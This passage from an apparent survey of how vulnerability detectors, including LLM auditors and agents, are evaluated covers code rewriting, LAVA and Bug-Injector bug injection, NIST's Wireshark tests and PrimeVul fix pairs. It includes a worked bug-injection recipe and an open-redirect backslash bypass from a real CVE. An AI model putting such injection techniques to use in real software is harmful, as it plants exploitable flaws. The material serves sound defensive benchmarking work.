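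The average F-score fell from 53% to 27% when the models received only the code, and from 62% to 48% when the prompt also named the type of weakness to look for. The number of false alarms per flawed program can be calculated from the published precision and recall as recall × (1 − precision) / precision. The table gives this number for five of the stronger models.

| False alarms per 100 flawed programs, calculated from Lu and colleagues' results | Code only: original | Code only: rewritten | Weakness named: original | Weakness named: rewritten |
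|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 4 | 8 | 8 | 15 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 | 13 | 4 | 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44 | 79 | 4 | 10 |
| Grok 4 | 40 | 87 | 4 | 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 76 | 96 | 50 | 94 |

If about half the programs were flawed, as the recall figures suggest, these numbers are close to false positive rates in per cent. Rewriting increased false alarms in nine of the ten comparisons. Naming the weakness greatly reduced false alarms for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.

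Claude Sonnet 4 was the only model whose F-score improved after rewriting, from 51% to 58% when the prompt named the weakness. Lu and colleagues saw that it recognised the transformations, and suggested that its training had prepared it for them. But its false alarms nearly doubled, and it found more flaws partly because it was flagging almost everything.

The increases may overstate the effect of rewriting. Lu and colleagues removed Juliet's telltale names and comments before applying the transformations, but the paper does not make clear whether the "original" programs in the comparison still had them. If they did, some of the extra false alarms came from losing these clues. All five models are well behind the best available in late 2026.

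More recent experiments have tested agents. *A Jagged Frontier* (2026) rewrote the code around known bugs and asked agents to repair the bugs, which is a different task from auditing. It found no stable ranking of models by robustness. Qwen 3.6-27B was among the least affected by the rewrites in one agent framework and the most affected in another.

Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis*, gave agents a codebase and asked them to produce an input that crashed the vulnerable version but not the fixed one. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 63.3% of the time on the original code and 36.8% on code rewritten to look like ordinary development work. Across six combinations of models and agent software, the average success rate fell from 32.8% to 20.4%. Giving GPT-5.6 Sol four times the budget did not close the gap.

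Zhu and colleagues examined 109 of GPT-5.6 Sol's failed runs on rewritten code. In 80% of them, the agent stopped before its budget ran out and submitted an input that triggered no vulnerability. These reports were unfounded, but they do not give a false positive rate because every codebase in the experiment contained a real vulnerability.

A similar experiment on clean code would need stronger evidence that the rewriting had not changed the program's behavior. Zhu and colleagues could confirm that each vulnerability was still there by rerunning an input known to trigger it, but clean code has no such input. Their other check, running each program's own tests, can miss a newly introduced flaw.

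## Injected bugs

Researchers who inject a bug try to create a real vulnerability in a host program, whereas a mutation tool makes a small change without checking whether it does any harm. The researchers usually keep an input that triggers the vulnerability. This input proves that the flaw exists, which removes the problem of equivalent mutants.

Simple edits that weaken a program's security do not reliably create such bugs. *LAVA* (Dolan-Gavitt, Hulin and colleagues, 2016) describes replacing a safer string-copying function in the bash command-line shell with the riskier `strcpy`, which made the shell crash immediately. Other edits may do nothing, and it is hard to tell which input, if any, reaches the changed code. The tool EvilCoder removes or weakens the checks between user input and a dangerous operation, as a careless programmer might. But it produces no triggering inputs, so, as Delaitre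 and colleagues point out, there is no guarantee that its edits create real bugs.

### How LAVA adds a bug

LAVA, short for Large-scale Automated Vulnerability Addition, adds out-of-bounds reads and writes to programs written in C. It works in five steps:

1. *Track the input.* LAVA runs the program on a sample file, labels every byte of the file, and follows each byte through the program's computations.
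2. *Find bytes that the program barely uses.* LAVA counts how many of the program's decisions each byte has influenced, and how many layers of computation separate a value in memory from the raw input. If both numbers are low, an attacker can set the value freely without changing what the program does next.
3. *Choose an attack point.* This is a function call, later in the run, with an argument that LAVA can corrupt.
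4. *Add a guarded error.* LAVA inserts code that corrupts the argument only if the unused bytes hold a particular "magic" value.
5. *Test the result.* LAVA compiles the program, writes the magic value into the sample file, and keeps the bug only if the program now crashes with a memory error. The altered file is the triggering input.

In the paper's running example, the original program copies some bytes from `s` to `d`:

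```c
memcpy(d, s, n + c);
```

LAVA changes the destination:

```c
memcpy(d + (b == 0x6c617661) * b, s, n + c);
```

The variable `b` holds four bytes of input that have not affected any of the program's decisions. The comparison equals 0 when it is false, so for almost every input the program adds nothing to `d` and works as before. If the four bytes match the magic number, which spells "lava" in ASCII, the comparison equals 1 and the destination moves by about 1.8 billion bytes. Only one of the 4.3 billion possible values of `b` has this effect. When `b` is not available at the attack point, LAVA adds a call to `lava_set` to store it and a call to `lava_get` to retrieve it.

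Many attempts to inject a bug fail. Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues tested 2,000 candidate bugs in each of four programs, and the share that worked ranged from about 10% in bash to 53% in readelf, which displays the contents of program files. But a single 16-kilobyte input gave more than 1.2 million candidates in tshark, the command-line version of Wireshark.

The researchers also put 2,265 working bugs into four small Unix utilities, together called LAVA-M, and ran two bug-finding tools on each program for five hours. One was a fuzzer, which runs a program on huge numbers of altered inputs and watches for crashes. The other used symbolic execution, which treats the input as unknowns and solves for values that reach a given point in the code. Together they found 41 bugs, or 1.8%. That figure depends heavily on one utility, `who`, which contained 2,136 of the bugs, many of them sharing an attack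 point. In the other three utilities, the tools found 23 of 129 bugs, or 18%.

### Fitting a known bug to a host

LAVA looks for unused input and builds a bug around it. Bug-Injector starts with an example of a bug and searches the host program for a place where the same mistake would cause a real bug. Kashyap, Ruchti and colleagues describe Bug-Injector in *Automated Customized Bug-Benchmark Generation* (2019). They all worked at GrammaTech, which also makes a static analyser.

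Each bug template contains a few lines of faulty code, a list of variables to fill in, and a condition that must hold for the code to fail. Bug-Injector runs the host program's tests and records the values of the variables at each statement. It then searches these records for a point where the condition holds, inserts the faulty code there using the host's variables, and reruns the test to check that the condition still holds, so that the test can serve as the input that triggers the bug.

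One template is a call to `memcpy` whose destination is a null pointer. In the text-search program grep, Bug-Injector found a point where a variable named `lastout` was null and another, `out_byte`, was greater than one. It inserted this line:

```c
memcpy(lastout + 0, prog, out_byte);
```

The template came from a three-line program used to test the Clang Static Analyzer, an open-source tool. The analyzer reports the mistake in that program but missed it in grep, where the null value came from elsewhere in the code.

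Kashyap and colleagues took 16 bug templates from the documentation and tests of Clang's analyser and another open-source tool, Infer. They checked that at least one of the two tools could find each bug in its original short example. They then injected the bugs into grep and the web server nginx, producing 591 programs with one injected bug each. Clang's analyser found 64% of the bugs with its default settings and 72% in a faster, shallower mode, while Infer found 46%. High recall on short examples is therefore weak evidence of high recall in larger programs.

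The two teams disagree about how rarely a bug should appear. Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues required each bug to appear on only a tiny fraction of inputs, because otherwise running the program would expose it. Kashyap and colleagues doubt that this matters for static analysers, which never run the program. They also note that the faulty code in some famous bugs, such as Heartbleed, runs on most inputs.

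### Why a list of injected bugs is not enough

An evaluator who counts every report that matches no injected bug as a false alarm assumes that the list of injected bugs is accurate and that the host program has no other bugs. Applying the result to ordinary software also requires assuming that injected bugs resemble natural ones, and any of these three assumptions can be false.

Injection can add flaws that are not on the list of injected bugs. The code that LAVA inserted to save a value sometimes read through an uninitialised pointer or used memory the program had already released. The tools under test found some of these accidental bugs, and Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues had to remove them and run the tests again. They wrote that a complete solution would probably require analysing the whole program, which would be too difficult to be practical.

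The host program also has bugs that nobody injected, and Kashyap and colleagues acknowledge that the known bugs may be only some of the total. On each copy of grep, which has about 12,000 lines, Clang's analyser gave roughly 115 warnings at its default settings and Infer gave about 23. On nginx, Clang's analyser gave about 500 and Infer about 140. Each copy had one injected bug, so an evaluator who treated all the other warnings as false alarms would put the precision of Clang's analyser below 1%. Many of those warnings may well be wrong, but nobody checked them, and Kashyap and colleagues don't present them as false alarms.

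This mistake penalises good auditors most. An auditor that found 20 old bugs in the host would have 20 false alarms counted against it, while a weaker auditor that missed them would have none.

Injection therefore measures recall directly, but an evaluator needs further checks to measure false alarms. Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues measured only misses. They thought false alarms would be easy to count for tools that supply an input to trigger each reported bug, because an evaluator can run the input on a version of the program that detects memory errors. But many tools only point to a line and describe a possible flaw. Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues could think of "no way to assess false alarm rate without extensive manual effort" for these tools.

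Running the auditor on the original host, before the injection, is a more limited test. The code at that spot did not yet contain the injected flaw, so a report of that flaw is a false alarm. The evaluator then has a flawed and a clean version of the same real code, and can calculate a discrimination rate from them. But this tests only the places where someone chose to inject a bug, so it can't show whether warnings elsewhere are false alarms.

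Evaluators also have to decide whether a warning describes the injected bug or something else nearby. Kashyap and colleagues ran Clang's analyser and Infer on LAVA-1, a set of 69 copies of the program `file`, each with one injected buffer overflow. In 11 copies, Clang's analyser gave a warning within five lines of the bug. Counting these as detections would give it a recall of 16%. But the researchers read the warnings and found that none was about a buffer overflow. Some concerned a function that the program had not declared properly. Infer gave no warnings near the injected bugs, so both tools had a recall of zero.

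### Traces left by the injector

Kashyap and colleagues were not surprised by the zeros, because most static analysers cannot reason accurately about LAVA's bugs. One injected line, which few programmers would write, multiplies a stored value by the result of four comparisons with magic numbers, two of them with the value's bytes reversed.

A detector could also find such a bug by recognising its form. Bundt, Fasano and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*, showed how much this can help a fuzzer called AFL. AFL has almost no chance of guessing a four-byte magic number, and it found only 15 of 861 injected bugs in day-long runs. When the researchers gave it a list of the constants in each compiled program, which includes the magic numbers, it found 655, although its ability to analyse the programs had not improved.

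LAVA's developers later made the guards harder to satisfy by combining three values from the input. One version requires *xy* − *z* = *C*, where *C* is a constant. Fuzzers bypassed this by setting *x* and *y* to zero, which reduces the guard to −*z* = *C*, again a condition on a single value.

An AI auditor that reads source code has more obvious clues, including the names `lava_set` and `lava_get` and the odd comparisons. Bug-Injector's changes blend in better because it reuses the host program's variables and each program was reformatted in a uniform style. Even so, the published grep example has an optional comment, "POTENTIAL FLAW", just above the injected line. A model that remembered the original program might also notice the added line.

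### Injected and natural bugs compared

*An Empirical Study on Benchmarks of Artificial Software Vulnerabilities* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2020) compared 2,669 artificial bugs with 80 real vulnerabilities from the CVE catalogue. Some of the artificial bugs came from LAVA-M and from Rode0day, a bug-finding competition that mostly used newer versions of LAVA. The rest came from the Cyber Grand Challenge, a 2016 competition run by the US military research agency DARPA, for which security experts wrote small vulnerable programs by hand.

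The researchers looked at the constants that the input must match to reach each bug, and whether the program transforms the input before comparing it, for instance by converting a character to a number.

| | LAVA-M | Rode0day | Cyber Grand Challenge | Real vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constants that are 32-bit integers | 92% | 87% | 21.5% | 17% |
| Constants that are single characters | 8% | 10% | 40% | 51% |
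| Cases where the program transforms the input | 0% | 8% | 40% | 61.8% |

The hand-written programs were the closest to real vulnerabilities on these measures, though their code had a simpler structure than real software.

Triggering a real vulnerability also usually takes more than the right constant. In one of the 80, the program copies text into a 128-byte buffer. An input can reach the faulty line harmlessly, because the buffer overflows only if the text is too long. LAVA-M's bugs have no such condition, so the program crashes as soon as the input contains the magic number.

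Geng and colleagues then made the bugs in one LAVA-M utility, `base64`, more realistic and ran AFL on each version five times. Using a realistic mix of constants made the bugs much easier to trigger, because a single character is easier to guess than a 32-bit number. Transforming the input first made them harder to trigger, and AFL triggered none. With both changes, AFL triggered more crashes than it did on the original `base64`. Unrealistic bugs can therefore make a tool look either better or worse.

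Bundt and colleagues compared injected and natural bugs in the same host programs. They ran eight fuzzers for more than 80 years of processor time, with some runs lasting 28 days. The fuzzers found 828 of the 978 bugs injected into 16 Rode0day programs, but none of the 50 natural bugs with CVE entries in those programs. Of the 150 injected bugs they missed, 96 were of a type that may be impossible to trigger.

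The researchers think the bugs' location is the likely explanation. LAVA can inject bugs only into code that runs on its sample inputs, so its bugs cluster along the main path that most inputs follow. The natural bugs were farther from that path. Location matters most for fuzzers, which have to reach a bug by running the program, and may matter less for an auditor that can open any file. But NIST's results show that injected bugs can also mislead evaluators of code-reading tools.

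### Existing and injected bugs in Wireshark

For its sixth tool exposition, NIST added bugs to an old version of Wireshark that already had 49 known ones. Delaitre and colleagues wanted the new bugs to use the program's existing data, leave its normal behaviour intact, appear on only a narrow range of inputs, come with a triggering input and look like a human programmer's work. They wrote a tool to search for suitable places, such as loops that write to a buffer, then made the changes by hand. They injected 26 bugs: eight uses of uninitialised pointers, nine pointers moved out of bounds, and nine bugs modelled on real ones in Wireshark.

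One bug in a program can hide another. If every input that would trigger the second bug triggers the first one earlier in the run, the program never reaches the second. NIST calls this bug shadowing. A static analyser may also miss the second bug if it can't continue past the first. To avoid shadowing, the team chose rarely run functions deep in the program. After adding each bug, they reran the triggering inputs for all the earlier ones. If an input set off the wrong bug, they fixed the conflict or removed the newest bug.

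For each bug, the team recorded the steps leading to the failure. Analysts compared the tools' warnings with these records and counted a warning as a true positive if it described the bug at one of the important steps. The same warning on the fixed version of Wireshark counted as a false positive.

Three of the eleven participating tools found none of the bugs. The table shows the other eight, which NIST identifies only by letter.

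| Tool | Recall: existing bugs | Recall: injected bugs | Discrimination rate: existing bugs | Discrimination rate: injected bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 18% | 31% | 14% | 31% |
| B | 16% | 19% | 12% | 15% |
| K | 10% | 12% | 6% | 12% |
| D | 10% | 31% | 4% | 19% |
| E | 6% | 35% | 6% | 35% |
| H | 6% | 35% | 6% | 35% |
| F | 2% | 42% | 2% | 42% |
| G | 0% | 31% | 0% | 31% |
| Average | 9% | 29% | 6% | 27% |

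The tools found injected bugs about three times as often as existing ones, and they ranked differently on the two sets. Tool F was the best on injected bugs but found only one of the 49 existing ones, so an evaluator who had only the injected bugs would have chosen the wrong tool. Tool G found eight injected bugs and no existing ones.

The injected bugs also made false alarms look rarer. The published rates imply that the eight tools made 34 correct reports of existing bugs and repeated nine of them, or 26%, on the fixed version. They made 61 correct reports of injected bugs and repeated four, or 7%. The percentages are uncertain because the numbers are small and several tools often reported the same bug. But the difference suggests that injected bugs were easier to tell apart from their fixes, as well as easier to find. These figures leave out any alarms on the fixed versions of bugs that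 a tool had missed, so they are not false positive rates.

NIST attributes part of the gap to the bugs' complexity, which its team rated by how hard each bug should be for a static analyser to find. Of the 49 existing bugs, 41 had medium or high complexity. Of the 26 injected bugs, ten had low complexity and ten had "extreme" complexity, meaning that a static analyser cannot be expected to decide them. Tools found between 25% and 69% of the low-complexity bugs in Wireshark, and only one tool found any of the extreme ones.

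The team created nine of the extreme bugs the same way, by adding ten times the length of the network packet to a valid pointer, which pushed it out of range. These are real bugs, but a static analyser can hardly tell the bad address from a good one because Wireshark's memory management is complicated. Delaitre and colleagues concluded that such bugs are of little use in a test and should not be used again.

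The gap also varied with the type of bug. Five tools found at least half of the seven injected initialisation errors, where a program uses a variable before giving it a value, but only two tools found any of the four existing ones. The pattern was reversed for calculation errors, where five tools found some of the eight existing bugs and no tool found any of the four injected ones. No single correction would therefore turn a score on injected bugs into a score on natural ones.

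### When the fixed version is too easy

NIST's other test programs had problems in their fixed versions, the ones that matter most for counting false alarms. The team used Bug-Injector to put 30 bugs into SQLite, a database engine. According to Kashyap and colleagues, NIST's staff had found the tool at least five times as fast as their manual process. But many of the bugs depended on a variable that the program sets once and an attacker cannot change.

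This affected both the buggy and the fixed versions of the code. Ten bugs that the team intended as buffer overflows instead requested zero bytes of memory, which could cause a different failure. In 14 of the fixes, the condition guarding the faulty line could never be true, so the line never ran. Some tools ignore code that cannot run, so for them these fixes were equivalent to deleting the line. Juliet's fixes that replace the input with a constant have a similar weakness.

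Tool K reported 26 of the 30 SQLite bugs and repeated 23 of those reports on the fixed version, so its recall was 87% and its discrimination rate 10%. Some of the repeated reports may concern the lines that can never run, and people could disagree about whether such reports are false alarms, as with the OWASP Benchmark. NIST advised readers not to draw conclusions from the SQLite results.

Four of the SQLite bugs also caused failures in the same function. When a tool warned about that function without describing how the program reached it, the analysts could not tell which of the four it had found.

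The team had a different problem with Sakai, an online learning system written in Java. They injected 30 SQL injection bugs, many of them by rewriting safe database queries. The original code used `prepareStatement`, a method that keeps the user's data separate from the database command. The flawed code joined the two into one string and used `createStatement` instead. A tool could tell the versions apart by the method name, without working out whether the data was dangerous. Discrimination rates on Sakai ranged from 40% to 67% among the tools that found anything, and NIST suspected that the difference in methods had raised them. NIST thought the fixed code should also have used `createStatement`, but with thoroughly filtered input, so that a tool would have to recognise the filtering to avoid a false alarm.

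## Vulnerable and fixed versions from real projects

Developers who repair a vulnerability leave two versions of the same code in the project's history, one with the flaw and one presumably without it. These fix pairs avoid two problems with injected bugs, because one programmer made the mistake by accident and another wrote the repair to protect users rather than to fill a test set. Public archives hold thousands of these pairs.

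### Mining a pair

Researchers usually start from a CVE and look for the commit (a recorded change to a project's code) that fixed it. They retrieve the project from just before and just after that commit and save both versions of each function that changed. They label the older version vulnerable and the newer one clean, or "benign".

One pair comes from mod_auth_mellon, an add-on that handles logins for the Apache web server. *CVE-2019-3877 Detail*, an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, describes the flaw as an open redirect, which lets an attacker use a link to a trusted site to send people to a different one. A Red Hat bug report links the CVE to the commit that fixed it. The patch, as CentOS distributes it, adds seven lines to one function. The outline below describes parts of that function in words, omits comments and error logging, and marks the added lines with plus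 signs.

```diff
 am_check_url(url):
     for each character in url:
         if it is a control character:
             return HTTP_BAD_REQUEST
+        if it is a backslash:
+            return HTTP_BAD_REQUEST
     return OK
```

The variable `url` holds the address the server is about to send the user's browser to. The loop checks it one character at a time. The first `if` rejects control characters, such as line breaks, whose codes are lower than that of a space. The old version had no other test, so it returned `OK` for any address made of printable characters.

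The developer's message in Entr'ouvert's *Fix redirect URL validation bypass* explains the attack. A victim clicks a link that logs them out of the trusted site and gives `https:\\malicious.example.org/` as the next page. The add-on treats this as a page on its own site and accepts it. Browsers silently turn the backslashes into forward slashes, so the victim lands on the attacker's site. The second `if` rejects every address that contains a backslash.

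### The argument from a fix pair

A detector that understands this flaw should flag the old version and stay silent on the new one. But treating an alarm on the new version as a false alarm, and silence as a sign of understanding, depends on five premises:

1. The old version had the flaw.
2. The repair removed it.
3. The flaw is visible in the code that the detector sees.
4. Nothing else in the fixed version deserves the alarm.
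5. The two versions do not differ in any other way that gives away the answer.

The CVE and the developer's message support the first premise if the researchers picked the right function. The other four premises need separate evidence, as `am_check_url` shows.

Rejecting all backslashes clearly stops the attack described in the message, but other repairs are less simple, and some are incomplete. The flaw may not be visible from the function alone, which doesn't mention how browsers treat a backslash or include the code that misreads the address. A detector without that knowledge can only guess, and we learn little from its guess about how it treats clean code.

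The fixed version may also deserve an alarm if it contains a different flaw. Yildiz, Teo and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLMs and LLM-based Agents in Practical Vulnerability Detection for Code Repositories*, showed both versions to OpenAI's GPT-4o. It cleared the old version and flagged the new one for weak input checking, mentioning open redirects among the dangers. The researchers scored both answers as wrong. However, two years after the first repair, Aimoto (2021), in *Prevent redirect to URLs that begin with '///'*, changed `am_check_url` again to fix a different open redirect. That flaw was probably already there in 2019, since nothing in the function rejected URLs beginning with `///`. GPT-4o's alarm may therefore have been partly right, but it deserves little credit because it also suggested SQL and command injection and gave no URL that would work.

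The repair also includes a comment explaining that backslashes can be used to get around the check. A language model could judge the function safe because of that comment, without determining whether the new code works.

### How PrimeVul chose its pairs

Many later studies take their pairs from PrimeVul, a dataset of C and C++ functions. *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2024) introduced it to correct faults in earlier collections. Researchers had usually labelled a function vulnerable if a security commit changed it, but developers often tidy up nearby code in the same commit, so many of those labels were wrong.

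Ding and colleagues merged four existing datasets and removed duplicates. They stripped spaces, tabs and line breaks from each function and computed a hash, a short fingerprint of the remaining text. They dropped any function whose hash was the same before and after a commit, because only its layout had changed. They kept only one copy of any function that appeared more than once. In one of the earlier datasets, 18.9% of the vulnerable functions in the test set had exact copies in the training set, so a model could score well on them by memorizing them.

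They then labelled a function vulnerable only if it met one of two rules:

- *OneFunc*: it is the only function that the security commit changed.
- *NVDCheck*: the CVE's description in the NVD names the function, or names its file and the commit changed no other function in that file.

`am_check_url` would qualify under OneFunc but not NVDCheck, because the description names neither the function nor its file. The dataset labels the fixed versions of the vulnerable functions "benign", along with functions that the same commits left unchanged. It contains 6,968 vulnerable and 228,800 benign functions from 755 projects.

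Earlier researchers had mostly split their data into training and test sets at random, so a model could train on the fixed version of a function and then be tested on the older, vulnerable version. Ding and colleagues sorted the commits by date, using the oldest 80% for training, the next 10% for tuning and the latest 10% for testing. They kept all functions from one commit in the same set.

Finally, they matched vulnerable functions with their fixed versions, keeping only pairs that shared at least 80% of their text. This gave 5,480 pairs, 564 of them in the test set. (Later studies use a test set of 435.)

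### Four outcomes for a pair

A detector gives a verdict on each version separately, so a pair has four possible outcomes. The detector can get both verdicts right, flag both versions, flag neither, or get them reversed by flagging only the fixed one. The share of pairs with both verdicts right is the same as the discrimination rate. The false positive rate on fixed versions is the sum of the "both flagged" and "reversed" shares.

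Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, worked out what to expect from a detector that ignores the code and flags any function with probability *p*:

- both right: *p*(1 − *p*)
- both flagged: *p*<sup>2</sup>
- neither flagged: (1 − *p*)<sup>2</sup>
- reversed: *p*(1 − *p*)

A detector that flags code at random (*p* = 0.5) produces each of the four possible outcomes for a pair a quarter of the time. A detector that always raises an alarm (*p* = 1) flags both versions of every pair, so it gets no pair right. Its F-score is still 0.67, like that of the text search for `strcpy`, so *AEGIS* (2026) also reports false positive rates.

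The product *p*(1 − *p*) is never more than a quarter, so a detector of this kind can be expected to get at most 25% of pairs right. A detector that scores lower is not necessarily worse than a coin. On average, a coin reverses as many pairs as it gets right, so it is better to compare those two numbers. The share of pairs right minus the share reversed equals recall minus the false positive rate, which is how OWASP scores tools on its Benchmark. Any detector that ignores the code scores zero on average.

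### The original results

Ding and colleagues trained five small open models on PrimeVul and tested them on the full test set, which has 695 vulnerable and 25,216 benign functions. All five were about 97% accurate, which is about what a detector would score by labeling every function benign.

They introduced a more useful score, the share of vulnerable functions that a model misses when its threshold is set to flag at most 0.5% of the benign ones. The best of the five models, CodeBERT, missed 89%. At that threshold, it would correctly flag about 78 vulnerable functions and raise up to 126 false alarms.

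The five models got only 1% to 3% of the pairs right and flagged neither version in 84% to 88%. When asked to reason step by step, the larger GPT-4 got 12.9% right but flagged both versions in 54.3%.

Ding and colleagues described this as no better than random guessing, which got 22.7% of pairs right in their trial. But GPT-4 seems to have had a weak ability to tell the versions apart, since it got about 73 pairs right and 47 reversed, whereas guessing would have produced roughly equal numbers of each. Still, it flagged 63% of the fixed functions.

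### Scores of newer models

In 2026, Cichoń and Dmitruk tested seven models on 200 PrimeVul pairs, showing them one function at a time and nothing else from the project. The models judged both versions correctly in 7% to 18% of pairs, with Grok 4.3 scoring highest. Claude Opus 4.8 got 9% and GPT-5.2 got 8%, while Qwen3-8B, a far smaller model, got 17%.

Qwen's apparent lead over Opus comes partly from inconsistency. Qwen reversed 6% to 12% of the pairs in each of six sets, while Opus reversed at most 4%. Cichoń and Dmitruk also tested 61 open models on a larger set of 1,000 pairs. For 37 of the 68 models in all, they could not distinguish the gap between correctly judged and reversed pairs from zero. Rather than guessing at random, most models tended to give both versions the same verdict, so their answers depended mainly on the code that the versions share.

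The same experiments show how misleading the F-score can be on pairs. GPT-5.2 had the highest F-score, or tied for it, on five of the six sets, but got only 8% to 12% of the pairs in those sets right. On the 1,000-pair set, it flagged both versions in 82% of pairs.

Models do better when they can look at the rest of the project. *SBVUL* (Pinzger, Stengg and colleagues, 2026) uses two agents in turn. The first searches the function and its repository for statements an attacker might exploit. The second gathers evidence on each candidate and confirms it, rules it out or marks it uncertain. The system flags a function if the second agent confirms at least one candidate. The table compares SBVUL's results on 200 PrimeVul pairs with GPT-4's in 2024 and with those of the two detectors that ignore the code.

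| Detector | Both right | Both flagged | Neither flagged | Reversed | Fixed versions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Always raises an alarm | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4, step by step | 12.9% | 54.3% | 24.5% | 8.3% | 62.6% |
| Qwen 3.8 agents | 23.5% | 18% | 53.5% | 5% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 agents | 26% | 32.5% | 37% | 4.5% | 37% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash agents | 29.5% | 54% | 10% | 6.5% | 60.5% |
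| Claude Opus 5.5 agents | 42% | 51.5% | 4% | 2.5% | 54% |

The best earlier result that Pinzger and colleagues accept as comparable is 33.8%, from VulTriage, a system that used GPT-4o. The reported result for another system, Phoenix, is 64.4%, but Phoenix had access to the answer because it wrote its specification of safe behaviour using the CVE description, the commit message and both versions of the code in the test pair.

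Opus 5.5 leads on the share of pairs with both verdicts right because it found 93.5% of the vulnerable functions. Qwen 3.8 found only 41.5% of them, but it raised fewer than half as many false alarms on fixed functions, so it would rank above Opus 5.5 on specificity.

Many of Opus 5.5's alarms on fixed functions were about something other than the repaired flaw. Pinzger and colleagues had another model, Sonnet 5.5, read the explanations. They then rescored the pairs, counting an alarm on a fixed function only if it described the flaw the patch removed. Under this scoring, Opus 5.5 got 75.5% of pairs right, which implies that every alarm was about something else in at least 59 of the 108 fixed functions it flagged. The main scores count these alarms as false, although Pinzger and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed function may contain other vulnerabilities.

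Most of the CVEs date from 2021 and 2022, so the models' training data may include the vulnerabilities and their fixes. But if the models had memorized the fixes, they should not have flagged so many fixed functions.

### JitVul

Yildiz and colleagues tested whether access to surrounding code helps by comparing plain models with agents on the same pairs of vulnerable and fixed functions. Their benchmark, JitVul, takes 879 CVEs from PrimeVul, covering 91 types of weakness, with at most ten CVEs per type. Each CVE supplies one pair, for a total of 1,758 functions. "Jit" stands for "just in time", because the benchmark simulates checking a function whenever a developer changes it.

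Yildiz and colleagues needed the commit that introduced each flaw as well as the one that fixed it. PrimeVul already identified the fix, so they searched the function's history for the change that had given it its vulnerable form. They acknowledge that this is an approximation. The last edit before the fix may have changed something harmless in a function that already had the flaw. There may also be years of unrelated work between the two commits, so an agent that reads other files can find differences unrelated to the fix.

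They compared three methods. The plain model was given only the function. The second method also supplied up to five functions that call it and five that it calls, chosen by textual similarity. The third was an agent that could request the function's callers, the functions it calls, or the full text of any function, and use each result to decide what to look at next.

The table shows the share of pairs that GPT-4o got right with each method and prompt. The worked examples were ten pairs of flawed and repaired snippets, with explanations.

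| Prompt | Function only | Related functions added | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 1.0% | 1.0% | 17.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 15.0% | 18.7% | 19.1% |
| Worked examples | 4.4% | 2.4% | 18.9% |
| Both | 17.6% | 18.8% | 18.9% |

The agent's large advantage with the basic prompt almost disappears when the plain model gets better instructions. With the smaller GPT-4o-mini, the agent scored 20.2%, against 11.8% for the best plain prompt. The agent's 20.2% was the highest score in the study, but it was still below the 25% expected from coin flips. Plain GPT-4o with the basic prompt had the highest F-score of any GPT-4o method, 0.66, but flagging everything would give almost exactly the same score.

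False alarms caused most of the failures. The plain models and those with added functions flagged both versions as vulnerable in roughly 40% to 95% of pairs, and the agents did so in about 35% to 50%. Yildiz and colleagues saw models overlook a missing check in the vulnerable version, then speculate about ways the new check in the fixed version might fail. The agents also searched the two versions unevenly. With the basic prompt, GPT-4o-mini averaged 5.85 tool calls for vulnerable versions and 1.79 for fixed ones.

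In one pair, the old version of a network program opened a device named by a remote user without checking that the name was a web address. The plain GPT-4o reported a buffer overflow in both versions, so it was right that the old one was vulnerable, but for the wrong reason. The agent looked up the calling function, flagged the old version for weak input checking and cleared the new one because of the added check.

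### Counting only reports that the fix removes

If an evaluator checks only whether a detector flagged a function, they can't tell a correct report from a mistaken one about the same function. In differential scoring, the evaluator runs the detector on the vulnerable and fixed versions and credits each report on the vulnerable version only if that report disappears after the fix. GPT-4o's buffer overflow report would get no credit because it appeared for both versions.

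*CheckerBench* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses vulnerable and fixed versions to test whether AI agents can write checkers, the rules that a static analyser uses to find a type of flaw. It has 300 tasks based on 297 CVEs in 167 projects and five language groups. The agent sees both the vulnerable code and the repair, so it isn't searching for an unknown flaw, and it has 50 minutes to write a checker. The evaluators then rebuild the checker and run it on both versions. For C and C++, the report that disappears in the fixed version must also be in a function that the patch changed, because otherwise a checker could earn credit for a report that vanished for an unrelated reason.

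On average across 21 combinations of models and agent software, 73.65% of attempts passed this before-and-after test, but only 32.30% passed every requirement. The other requirements covered the quality of the agent's work, whether the checker captured the cause of the flaw, whether it was hard-coded to one case, and how many false alarms it raised.

The false alarm requirement is needed because a checker can pass the before-and-after test and still be useless. For example, a checker that flagged every function without a test for backslashes would report the old `am_check_url` and not the new one, but it would also flag nearly every other function in the project. He and colleagues therefore ran the checkers on a wider body of code and had Claude Opus 5 judge a sample of the alerts. A checker failed if more than 25% of its sampled alerts were false. In an analysis of 4,360 failed attempts,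 they attributed 16% mainly to excess false alarms and nearly 4% to checkers fitted too closely to one patch.

A report that still appears when the fixed version is audited is harder to interpret. In the Wireshark exercise, NIST's analysts counted such a report as a false positive if it had matched the known bug. A report about something else may describe another real flaw that the developers did not fix. Differential scoring can justify withholding credit for that report, but it cannot justify calling the report false.

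### Fixed functions and ordinary code

Most functions in a program give little reason for suspicion, and a detector can clear many of them simply because they contain nothing risky. A fixed function usually handles data that an attacker can influence, and it often still contains the operation that made it dangerous before someone changed a few lines. Pinzger and colleagues found that the patch left every exploitable statement unchanged in 113 of their 200 pairs, and that 58 patches only added code, typically a check before the risky operation. In such cases, a detector has to recognize the check and determine that it is sufficient before it can clear the fixed version.

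Ding and colleagues' accuracy and F-scores for the five small models imply false positive rates between 0.6% and 1.1% on the full test set. On the fixed functions in the pairs, the same models had rates between 9% and 14%, or 11 to 15 times as high. Risse and Böhme's models showed a smaller gap in the same direction, flagging repaired code about five times as often as ordinary clean code.

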